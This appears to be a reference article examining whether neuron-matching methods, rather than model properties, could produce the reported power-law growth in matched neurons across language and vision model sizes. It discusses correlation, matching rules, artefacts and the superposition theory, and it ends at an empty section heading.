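# Could neuron-matching procedures themselves produce apparent scaling laws?

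## What is counted when neurons are matched, and what an artefact would be

Neuron matching is a way of comparing separately trained neural networks. Researchers feed two networks the same text or images, record how each internal unit responds, and look for pairs of units, one from each network, that respond alike. The number of pairs they find is the match count. In June 2026, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues reported in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that this count grows with model size as a power law, in language models of up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and vision models of up to 5 billion. This pattern may reflect a property of the networks, or the matching procedure may produce it, because a bigger network offers more units to compare and more ways for the comparison to go wrong.

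### Neurons, activations and correlation

Most of the models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces: a text into tokens (words or parts of words), an image into square patches. It represents each piece as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result:

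m = φ(W·h + b)

A neuron is one coordinate of m, and its activation on a token or patch is that coordinate's value. GPT2-medium, a small language model by today's standards, has 98,304 neurons. The largest language models that Dravid and colleagues compared have about two million neurons.

Run ten million tokens through a model and every neuron yields a list of ten million numbers. To compare neuron u in one model with neuron v in another, researchers line up the two lists over the same T positions and compute the Pearson correlation:

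r(u, v) = (1/T) · Σₜ [(uₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] · [(vₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

Here μ is a neuron's average activation and σ its standard deviation. The result is 1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose u has the activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 on five tokens and v has 0, 0, 40, 0, 10. Their correlation is 1, although v's activations are ten times as large. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose correlation in *Convergent Learning* because it does not depend on scale. They repeated their comparison with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

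The correlation between two neurons depends on the inputs as well as on the neurons. If one neuron fires on commas and another on commas and semicolons, the two will look nearly identical on text with few semicolons.

A matching rule then turns the table of correlations into a list of pairs. Dravid and colleagues keep mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model, and call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. The table has 9.7 billion correlations for two models the size of GPT2-medium, and four trillion for two models with two million neurons each.

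### What the exponent means

A power law for the match count has the form

count = c · N^α

where N is the number of neurons, c is a constant and α is the exponent. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope α. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times the neurons give 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times the matches. The matched share, count divided by N, meanwhile drops to 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4 of what it was. An exponent of 1 would mean that a fixed percentage of neurons finds a partner at every size, and an exponent of 0 that the count ignores size altogether.

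Dravid and colleagues fit exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their language models range from roughly 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase, so the fitted curves correspond to roughly 7 to 15 times as many matches in the largest models as in the smallest. On this result, larger models have more neurons in common, but those neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The claim about share depends on the exponent being right, which is harder to establish than that the number of matches grows.

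### Why anyone counts matches

A network's architecture doesn't determine which neuron will do which job. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Training also starts from random weights. So when two networks develop neurons that respond alike, the obvious explanation is the data, or more broadly the world that the data record. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that some visual concepts are inherent in the natural world and that models with different architectures and tasks learn them.

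Researchers also match neurons across models to find ones that are easier to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that neurons which recur across models are more likely to carry a single meaning. If so, researchers can use recurrence to look for interpretable neurons without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. The recurring neurons they inspected usually had clear interpretations; one, for example, fires when the previous token contains a comma.

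Researchers have been matching neurons across networks for about a decade. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points and paired their units layer by layer. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fourth layer, 92% had none. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues extended the search to eight quite different vision models, kept only mutual nearest neighbours, and coined the name Rosetta Neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied language models, using five training runs of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They compared every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5% recur. The 2026 paper studied the number of matched neurons itself, plotting it against model size across several model families.

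In earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, 4.16% of neurons in GPT2-small passed their test for recurring neurons, compared with 1.23% in the larger GPT2-medium. This works out to a small drop in the number of recurring neurons, from around 1,500 of GPT2-small's 36,864 to around 1,200 in GPT2-medium, whereas a power law with a positive exponent would predict an increase. Their test was stricter than mutual nearest neighbours because it required a correlation well above a baseline, so the two results do not contradict each other outright, but they suggest that the trend can depend on what counts as a match. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small, yet only 1.26% of them passed. Size alone cannot explain that difference, and Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

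The case for treating single neurons as meaningful units has since become stronger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into readable pieces. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are readable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The same article reports an objection from Neel Nanda of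 Google DeepMind that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from guaranteed to give a complete picture.

If these estimates are roughly right, many interpretable neurons have no close counterpart in other models. A match may still be evidence that a neuron is interpretable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. If the share of matched neurons falls as models grow, that would not by itself mean that larger models are becoming harder to interpret.

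### Artefacts and baselines

An artefact is a feature of a result that comes from the measuring procedure rather than the thing measured. The standard cautionary example is a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. A scan contains many places to test, so some pass by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many at once.

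*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. In its own demonstration, an untrained language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the conventional significance level, and a simple classifier reading that activity did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The paper treats another kind of case as harder, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than what a random network gives.

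The usual way to check for an artefact is to run the same procedure on a baseline, or null, which is data without the structure of interest. If the baseline produces the same curve, the curve is not evidence of that structure. Choosing what to remove is difficult. A network with random weights has nothing learned from training, but it keeps its architecture and still receives real text with real regularities. *The Dead Salmons* lists several such nulls, including random weights and random rotations of a network's activity, and points out that they are suited to different questions.

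### Three ways the count could mislead

Dravid and colleagues ask whether the matching procedure could itself induce the trend. That question has three parts, and the way of separating them here is this reference's own reasoning and not theirs. Write the match count as

M(N) = F(N) + q(N) · S(N)

where S is the number of pairs that truly correspond, q is the fraction of those pairs that the rule finds, and F is the number of pairs it returns by accident.

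The growth in matched pairs could be an artefact. Mutual nearest neighbours matches neurons by the rank of their correlations, not the strength. Every neuron has a most correlated neuron in the other model, however weak the correlation, so the rule can return pairs from pure noise. A bigger model supplies more candidates. If F rises with N and makes up much of the total, the count will climb even if the models share no more than before. The salmon example had the same problem. How serious it is here depends on how fast F rises, which we can calculate.

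Growth could also be real while the fitted exponent is wrong. Suppose S grows as N^a and the fraction of true pairs found falls as N^(−b). With few accidental pairs, the fitted exponent is then a − b. A rule that finds 80% of true pairs in the smallest models and 60% in models fifty times larger lowers the exponent by about 0.07, so a true exponent of 0.67 would be reported as 0.60. Only a severe loss could make a constant share (exponent 1) look like a shrinking one with exponent 0.6, because the fraction found would have to fall from 80% to about 17% over the same range.

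Near-duplicate neurons are one plausible source of such losses. If three neurons in one model all have the same nearest neighbour in the other, at most one of those matches can be mutual. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many apparent duplicates they found, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. In their comparison, the smaller of two GPT-2 models had more redundant weights. That pattern would make the fitted exponent too high rather than too low, but two models are too few to show how duplication changes with size.

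The remaining possibility is that the count grows with the right exponent, but people misread it. Two networks can share a space of activity without sharing the individual neurons that span it. Li and colleagues found something close to this in their image classifiers. Small groups of units spanned subspaces common to several networks, but the units' directions within those subspaces differed between networks.

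Matching can miss the difference even in models with two neurons. Suppose model A's two neurons carry two unrelated features, x and y, each with variance 1. Model B carries the same features, but its neurons are rotated by 30 degrees, so one responds to 0.87x + 0.5y and the other to 0.87y − 0.5x. Neither neuron in B cleanly detects either feature, since a quarter of its variance comes from the other one. Yet each has a correlation of 0.87 with one neuron in A and at most 0.5 with the other, so the rule counts both as matched. In a large model, a rising count could therefore reflect a larger shared space, or a closer overlap between spaces, with no rise in the number of neurons that do the same job.

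In the terms of *The Dead Salmons*, this last error is a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed about it, whereas a missing correction for chance is an estimation error. Better statistics can fix the estimation error without fixing the mismatch.

A check for one of these artefacts does not necessarily test for the others. In one test, Dravid and colleagues shuffle one model's activations so that the two models' inputs no longer correspond. If few matches survive, accidental pairs of that kind cannot explain the growth. But shuffling destroys both shared neurons and a shared space, so the test cannot show which of the two the models had in common. It also leaves no true pairs to find, so it cannot show what fraction of them the matching rule misses. A baseline that replaces neurons with random mixtures of those neurons keeps the shared space. It can show whether individual neurons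 match better than arbitrary directions do, but it cannot show how many true pairs the rule misses either.

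## How neurons in two models are matched

To match neurons, researchers choose inputs, align the two models' activations, correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, apply a matching rule, and count the pairs. The rule has the most obvious effect on the count, since two sensible rules can give different results from the same correlations, but the earlier choices affect it too.

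### Choosing and aligning the inputs

For language models, Dravid and colleagues used text from the Pile, a large public collection. For vision, they paired an image generator with a model that analyses images. The generator produced 50,000 images spread evenly over the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The researchers fed these synthetic images to the other model.

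Model families tend to have their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so two models often split the same text differently. Suppose one tokenizer splits "unlocking doors" into "un", "locking" and " doors", and another splits it into "unlock", "ing" and " doors". The two models then have no common position inside "unlocking". Dravid and colleagues keep only the boundaries that fall at the same byte of the text in both tokenizations, which leaves two spans, "unlocking" and " doors". If a neuron in the first model has an activation of 0 on "un" and 6 on "locking", its value for "unlocking" is the average, 3.

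Vision models can differ in patch size, which causes the same problem. The researchers arrange a neuron's activations in a grid with one value per patch. They enlarge the coarser grid to the size of the finer one by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of nearby values. They also drop tokens that have no location in the image.

Both procedures blur the activations. A neuron that responds to word endings loses some of its signal when its activation on "ing" is averaged with its activation on "unlock". In language models this probably doesn't create a trend, because a family normally uses one tokenizer at every size, so the blurring should lower the whole curve without changing its slope. In the vision models, the amount of resampling can change with size. The smallest model compared from OpenCLIP, a family trained on captioned images, has 16-pixel patches,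 while the larger ones have 14-pixel patches. The generators paired with them also come from three different families as size increases. It is hard to say whether these changes would raise or lower the count.

### The table of correlations

Researchers also have to decide which neurons are candidates for a match. Li and colleagues considered only units in the same layer, whereas Dravid and colleagues compared neurons across all layers. So did Gurnee and colleagues, who found that a neuron's best match tends to lie at a similar depth in the other model. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, pairing layers and the neurons inside them at the same time. In GPT2-medium, a neuron has 4,096 candidates in a single layer and 24 times as many in the whole model.

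To make the matching rules easier to compare, the table below gives invented correlations for two models, A and B, with four neurons each.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **a2** | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| **a3** | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| **a4** | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Neurons a1 and a2 both closely resemble b1. Neurons a3 and b3 are moderately alike. Neuron a4 has almost nothing in common with any neuron in model B.

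### Best match, with or without a cut-off

The simplest rule matches each neuron in A with its most correlated neuron in B. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching, because several neurons in A may share a partner. In the example, a1 and a2 both go to b1, a3 goes to b3, and a4 goes to b4, which makes four pairs. Starting from B gives a different set of four pairs, in which b1 and b2 both go to a1, and a2 has no partner. The number of pairs always equals the number of neurons in the starting model, because each of them has a best match.

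Semi-matching is more useful as a score, the average correlation of the matched pairs, but this score is affected by layer size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate the problem with three toy networks. X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common. Z has six neurons, which together match all of X's and all of Y's. Semi-matching gives a perfect score to X and Z and to Y and Z, although X and Y score zero. A wide layer therefore tends to look similar to whatever it is compared with, so the score should show some increase with model size for that reason alone.

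With a cut-off, the rule can be used to count the neurons that have a match. If the minimum correlation is 0.5, two neurons in A have a match (a1 and a2), but only one in B does (b1). Li and colleagues used this kind of test to measure the share of neurons without a match. That share rose from the first layer through the second (37%) and third (63%) to a peak above 75% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

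Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter version of this test. For each neuron in one GPT-2 model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other training runs, subtracted a baseline from rotated neurons, and averaged the four differences. A neuron passed if the average exceeded 0.5. They counted neurons in the starting model, so two that shared a partner could both pass.

The advantage of a fixed cut-off is that a match means the same degree of similarity at every model size. But researchers have to choose the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is "no principled threshold".

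### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest neighbours uses no cut-off and pairs two neurons if each is the other's best match. The example has three such pairs: a1 with b1, a3 with b3, and a4 with b4. Neuron a2 is unmatched because its best match, b1, correlates more strongly with a1, and b2 is unmatched because its best match, a1, correlates more strongly with b1.

Dravid and colleagues' 2023 paper on Rosetta Neurons took the rule of keeping only mutual nearest neighbours from earlier work on image matching, where these pairs are called "best buddies". That work had shown that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. Dravid and colleagues conclude that keeping only these pairs discards noisy matches. This is a good reason to prefer mutual pairs to one-sided ones, but it doesn't show that mutual pairs are rare between unrelated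 sets of neurons.

The rule also treats the two models symmetrically and works for models of different sizes. It needs little memory, because a program can track the largest value in each row and column as it computes the correlations, without storing the full table.

Because the rule sets no minimum correlation, it counts weak and strong pairs equally. The pair a4 and b4, with a correlation of 0.12, adds one to the count, as does the pair a1 and b1, with 0.90. At a correlation of 0.12, one neuron's activation accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in the other's. The rule also always finds at least one pair (ties aside), even in a table of pure noise, because the largest correlation in the table is the largest in both its row and its column. The number of additional pairs that noise produces depends on the number of neurons.

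Mutual top-k relaxes the rule by requiring only that each neuron be among the other's k most correlated. The 2023 paper used k = 5, and the 2026 paper uses k = 1 by default. With k = 2, the example yields six pairs from four neurons per model: a1 and a2 each pair with both b1 and b2, and the pairs a3–b3 and a4–b4 remain. When k is above 1, a neuron can belong to several pairs, so the number of pairs is not the same quantity as the number of matched neurons.

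### One-to-one assignment

Li and colleagues' other main rule gives every neuron a partner of its own. When both models have N neurons, it looks for the reordering π of model B's neurons that maximises the total correlation:

Σᵢ r(aᵢ, b_π(i))

There are N! reorderings, far too many to try, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently. In the example, the best reordering pairs a1 with b2, a2 with b1, a3 with b3 and a4 with b4, for a total of 1.77. Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 instead gives 1.72. The best reordering leaves out the strongest correlation in the table, between a1 and b1, because swapping the pairings raises a2's correlation by more than it lowers a1's.

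One-to-one assignment always returns N pairs, whether it is given two copies of the same network or two tables of random numbers. Without a similarity cut-off, the number of pairs therefore doesn't show how alike two models are. A power law in N fitted to that number would have an exponent of exactly 1, whatever the models had learned.

| Rule | Pairs with no cut-off | Pairs at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
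| Best match, starting from A | 4 | 2 |
| Best match, starting from B | 4 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 3 | 1 |
| Mutual top-2 | 6 | 2 |
| One-to-one assignment | 4 | 1 |

Two matching rules can keep the same number of pairs but not the same pairs. At a cut-off of 0.5, mutual nearest neighbours keeps only the pair a1 and b1, while one-to-one assignment keeps only a2 and b1.

The case for one-to-one assignment is that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so if two networks differed only in that order, the rule would match every neuron correctly. In practice, Li and colleagues found that semi-matching and one-to-one assignment agreed for most first-layer units, especially the highly correlated ones. Where the two disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggested that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network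 has six filters for human faces and another has five, one-to-one assignment pairs the sixth face filter with an almost unrelated unit.

Li and colleagues then dropped the requirement that each unit have a single partner. They trained a layer to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predicting each unit took an average of 4.7 units and gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, the average was 2.5 units. The method failed in the three later layers, where predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why. They also clustered units from both networks together and found groups of unequal size. One cluster had four units from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects.

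They concluded that the early layers mix two kinds of code. Some units have a single counterpart in the other network, and others correspond only as a small group. Pairwise matching handles the groups badly. The green-object units are clearly shared between the networks, but it isn't clear whether they should count as one match, three or four.

### Soft and partial matching

One-to-one assignment requires networks of equal size. Researchers can adapt it to unequal networks by matching every neuron in the smaller one and leaving some in the larger one unmatched, but Khosla and Williams showed that this version favours wide layers, just as semi-matching does.

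Their alternative comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each of the Nₐ neurons in A holds 1/Nₐ of a total mass of one, and each of the N_b neurons in B must receive 1/N_b of it. A neuron may split its mass between several partners. The method looks for the plan P that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · r(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the mass sent from aᵢ to bⱼ. When the networks are the same size, the best plan is the one-to-one assignment. In the example with X, Y and Z, soft matching rates Z as 50% correlated with each of the smaller networks, which is more sensible than a perfect score. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports soft-matching scores as averages over five cross-validation folds. Cross-validation here means choosing the pairing on some of the inputs and scoring it on the rest, so that pairs which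 correlate by luck on one set of inputs don't inflate the result.

Soft matching still has to assign all of each neuron's mass to neurons in the other model. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, match only a fraction s of the mass. In one simulation, they compared a reference population of 100 neurons with two candidates. The first contained counterparts of all 100 plus 60 neurons of pure noise, and the second contained counterparts of only 80. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.42 against 0.34, because it had to match the noise neurons too. Partial matching correctly scored the first higher, 0.72 against 0.65.

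However, the researcher has to choose s. Kapoor and colleagues plot the cost of the matching against the share left unmatched and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. In another simulation, two populations of 120 and 190 neurons each had 100 neurons that carried signal. This approach gave s = 0.47, a little below the 0.53 needed to keep every true pair. They call this way of choosing s a heuristic and warn that it fails when the curve has no clear bend.

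The choice of s is a serious difficulty for counting matches. Partial matching between two models with N neurons each returns s·N pairs, so choosing s amounts to choosing the count. In the 4×4 example, s = 1/2 gives a1–b1 and a3–b3, while s = 3/4 gives a1–b2, a2–b1 and a3–b3. A scaling law for partial matches would describe where the bend falls at each model size. Running time also grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of neurons, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method on very large problems.

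Some researchers doubt that strict matching is the right approach. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of mapping one network's responses onto another's, using image networks that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. Soft matching predicted responses less well than more flexible maps did. More surprisingly, it was also worse at telling one layer from another, where a strict method ought to do well. The networks' responses were close to linearly related before the nonlinearity in each layer and less so after it. The best map undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the nonlinearity.

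A low match count is therefore only weak evidence that two networks learned different things. The pairs that strict matching finds can still be real matches. When Kapoor and colleagues generated the images that most excite each unit in two image classifiers, the two units' images were nearly identical for pairs in the top 10% of matches and clearly different for pairs in the bottom 10%.

### Hubs and duplicated neurons

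A hub is a neuron that is the nearest neighbour of many neurons in the other model. In the example, b1 is a small hub because it is the nearest neighbour of both a1 and a2. Hubs can arise when the other model has several copies of the same neuron. They could also arise when a neuron responds to something so general that many neurons without a proper counterpart correlate with it slightly.

Near-duplicate neurons are common enough to matter for matching. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the same model that respond to the same word, though some respond differently depending on whether the word is capitalized or preceded by a space. Very few had identical weights. They took this as support for two explanations: the neurons may agree on common inputs while responding to different rare ones, or they may compute the same thing with independent errors that average out.

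The rules treat such groups very differently. The table below gives this report's own reasoning and assumes that the copies correlate more strongly with each other across the two models than with anything else, and well above any cut-off.

| Rule | Five copies in A, one in B (a hub) | Five copies in A, three in B |
|---|---|---|
| Best match above a cut-off, counted in A | 5 | 5 |
| Best match above a cut-off, counted in B | 1 | 3 |
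| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Mutual top-5 | 5 | 15 |
| One-to-one assignment | 1, plus 4 poor pairs | 3, plus 2 poor pairs |
| Partial matching, with s well chosen | 1 | 3 |

With mutual nearest neighbours, small differences between nearly equal correlations determine how many pairs are counted. Gurnee and colleagues' 105 neurons for the beginning of a sequence are an extreme case. If another model had about as many, that one concept could contribute anywhere from one pair to about a hundred, and the count could change with a different sample of text.

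The 2023 paper dealt with duplicates by also matching the image generator with itself. It grouped generator neurons that were mutual neighbours into clusters and counted each cluster as one concept, which typically left around 50 concepts. The 2026 match count is instead the number of matched pairs. If larger models contain more copies of each neuron, and this is true of both models in a comparison, the number of pairs can grow even when the number of shared concepts stays the same.

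## The reported scaling law for matched neurons

Several groups have counted matched neurons, but only Dravid and colleagues (2026), who matched them by mutual nearest neighbours, appear to have fitted a power law to the count.

### The models and the data

The language models come from the public Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers used only base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. For each pair of models, they ran about ten million tokens of the Pile through both, a tenth as many as Gurnee and colleagues used.

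Each point on a curve comes from two models of similar size in different families, such as Pythia-410M and OPT-350M. Its horizontal position is the average of their neuron counts. Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed. Two families also differ in training text, tokenizer and design details, so a match between them is better evidence that a neuron isn't a quirk of one training recipe. These differences stay roughly constant along a curve because every point on it uses the same families. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of tokens, so within that family a trend with size can't come from larger models having seen more text.

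No single curve covers the whole range of sizes:

| Curve | Smallest models (parameters) | Largest models (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia–OPT | 160M, 125M | 12B, 13B |
| OPT–Qwen2.5 | 1.3B, 1.5B | 30B, 32B |
| Pythia–GPT-2 | 160M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.5B |
| OPT–Pythia–GPT-2 | 125M, 160M, 124M | 1.3B, 1.4B, 1.5B |
| Pythia–OPT–Qwen2.5 | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 12B, 13B, 14B |

The range from 40 thousand to 2 million neurons therefore combines different curves. The exponents imply growth of 7 to 15 times over this range, but this is an extrapolation, and no one measured that growth between any particular pair of families.

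In the vision comparisons, the image generators are diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. The design follows the 2023 paper by Dravid and colleagues, which used an older kind of image generator. The researchers used generated images rather than photographs because a generator has activations only for images it is producing. The models that analyse the images learned in different ways: OpenCLIP from captioned images, DINOv2 by learning to match the output of a copy of itself, and Pixio by filling in hidden parts of images. These models have between 80 million and 5 billion parameters, and between 40 thousand and 600 thousand neurons.

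The DINOv2 curve is free of the changes in patch size and generator that could distort other vision curves. Its three generators belong to one family and all use 16-pixel patches, and the three DINOv2 models all use 14-pixel patches. The DINOv2 curve's exponent is in the same range as the others, so those changes probably don't explain the vision result, although the curve covers only three sizes.

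For the three-family curves, the researchers took the model shared by two comparisons and kept only its neurons that had a partner in both. For OPT, Pythia and GPT-2, they kept Pythia neurons with one partner in OPT and another in GPT-2. Those two partners don't have to match each other. If a Pythia neuron has a correlation of 0.7 with each, the partners' correlation with each other could still be about zero (this reference's own calculation, from the lower bound 2·0.7² − 1 = −0.02). Requiring both matches is a stricter test of the Pythia neuron, but it doesn't establish that all three models contain the same neuron.

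### The fitted curves

The researchers fitted a straight line to each curve on logarithmic axes by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision, and R², the share of the variation in log(count) that the line accounts for, was about 0.99. This R² is less impressive than it looks, because each curve has only three to six points and the counts rise steadily.

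Dravid and colleagues treat the exponent as the important quantity and expect the constant c to depend on the families and the set-up. This is reasonable as long as a choice of method changes the count by the same factor at every size. They also divided each network into 12 bands by depth to see where the matched neurons were. The matches were spread over many bands, so no single region of the network produces the trend. The pattern varied, though, and Pythia-6.9B, for example, had more matches in its early layers. Two baselines, one with untrained networks and one with shuffled inputs, showed no comparable growth.

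No independent group appears to have replicated the scaling law yet. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since the trained models already exist and matching took 8 GPUs about half an hour for the smallest language models and a day for the largest. The closest related work, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), follows neurons through training rather than across model sizes and uses a matching rule like that of Gurnee and colleagues, so it tests neither the scaling exponent nor the matching rule used to obtain it.

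### Why a limited budget would give a power law

Dravid and colleagues offer a theory of why the number of matched neurons should grow more slowly than the network. They propose that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature is some pattern in the data, such as a closing bracket or a dog's ear. On this view, only features that get a neuron largely to themselves produce matches, because the others share neurons in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

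The theory ranks features by importance, meaning how much they help the network reduce its errors. The feature of rank r has importance

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score s_r, measured on the neuron that represents it best. The score is the variance the feature contributes to that neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. A score of 3 means that three quarters of the neuron's variance comes from the feature.

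Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. If the neuron is a noisy reading of the feature and both signal and noise are Gaussian, the uncertainty left after the reading is 1/(1 + s). Raising s from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, while raising it from 9 to 10 only reduces it from 0.100 to 0.091. Each feature's value in the theory is therefore w_r · log(1 + s_r).

Isolation is also limited. The theory assumes that the average variance per neuron stays bounded, so the total variance grows no faster than N. Because isolating a feature requires a signal that stands out above the noise, the total isolation is limited too. The network then solves this problem:

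maximise Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could do better by moving some from one feature to another. This means that w_r/(1 + s_r) has the same value for all of them, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank r₀. Features beyond r₀ receive no isolation and stay mixed.

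The budget determines r₀. When r₀ is large, the scores add up to approximately r₀^β/(β − 1), and setting this equal to κN shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The theory assumes that a feature produces a match if its isolation reaches some threshold τ. Features up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β) reach it. This rank is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the match count also grows as N^(1/β).

For example, if β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, then r₀ is 1 + √N. A network of 10,000 neurons isolates about 100 features to some degree, and about 50 of them reach the threshold. A network of a million neurons isolates about 1,000, and about 500 reach it. A hundredfold increase in neurons yields only ten times as many matches because most of the added neurons go toward isolating the important features even more cleanly.

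### How well the theory explains the exponents

Since α = 1/β, an exponent of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2 and 0.7 to β ≈ 1.4. But Dravid and colleagues assume that importance follows a power law and don't measure β separately. Any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so the theory would have fitted 0.3 or 0.9 equally well. A real test of the theory would be to estimate β from the data and use it to predict the exponent. The theory also requires importance to fall at similar rates in text and images, because both gave similar exponents.

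A more serious problem, by this reference's own reasoning, is that the formulas above require the cleanest neurons to isolate a feature almost perfectly. A network with R matched neurons must isolate its most important feature with a score of about (1 + τ)·R^β. With 1,000 matched neurons and τ = 1, this is about 2 million if β = 2, and about 39,000 if β = 1.43. Two neurons that each have an isolation score of s for the same feature have a correlation of s/(1 + s), so even the lower score implies a correlation of about 0.99997, which is hard to believe for models with different training data and tokenizers.

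The theory gives an exponent below 1 only because it lets purity rise without limit. Suppose instead that no neuron can be more than 99% pure. Once the top features reach this limit, the network can't devote more capacity to them, so the extra goes to new features. The number of isolated features then grows in proportion to N, which is an exponent of 1.

The matching rule also differs from the one the theory assumes. Dravid and colleagues set τ above 1 so that two features can't be assigned to the same neuron. By their formula, a matched pair should then have a correlation above 0.5, but mutual nearest neighbours has no such minimum. Gurnee and colleagues used the rule closest to the theory, and they found fewer recurring neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small. With an exponent of 0.6, GPT2-medium should have had about 1.8 times as many. Two models can't refute a scaling law, but the theory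 should have done best on this comparison.

The evidence for superposition is mixed. Dravid and colleagues cite work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT for the assumption that networks remain in superposition as they grow. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the MIT researchers examined the same four families of language models and found that the models, at sizes up to about 70 billion parameters, represent all tokens with overlapping vectors. This supports the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. However, the researchers looked at the output layer, not MLP neurons. And in the regime they describe, a model's error barely depends on how common different concepts are, whereas in the theory of matched neurons the exponent depends only on the distribution of importance. The two accounts can both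 be right because they concern different quantities, but the MIT work only partly supports the theory of matched neurons.

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B is evidence against the idea that most unmatched neurons are mixtures. But Neel Nanda thinks the audit defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

A power law with the right exponent can arise without mixtures, as a deliberately crude example of this reference's own shows. Suppose that every neuron represents exactly one feature, and that each network of N neurons picks its N features at random from a pool of A. Two networks will share N²/A features on average. If the pool grows as N^1.4, the number they share grows as N^0.6. Networks with 10,000 neurons would share about 250 features, and networks with a million would share about 4,000. Larger networks share a smaller fraction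 of their features because the pool grows faster than the networks do, not because their neurons are more polysemantic.

The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, which the crude alternative does not predict. Testing this prediction requires evidence other than the match count.

### The simulation

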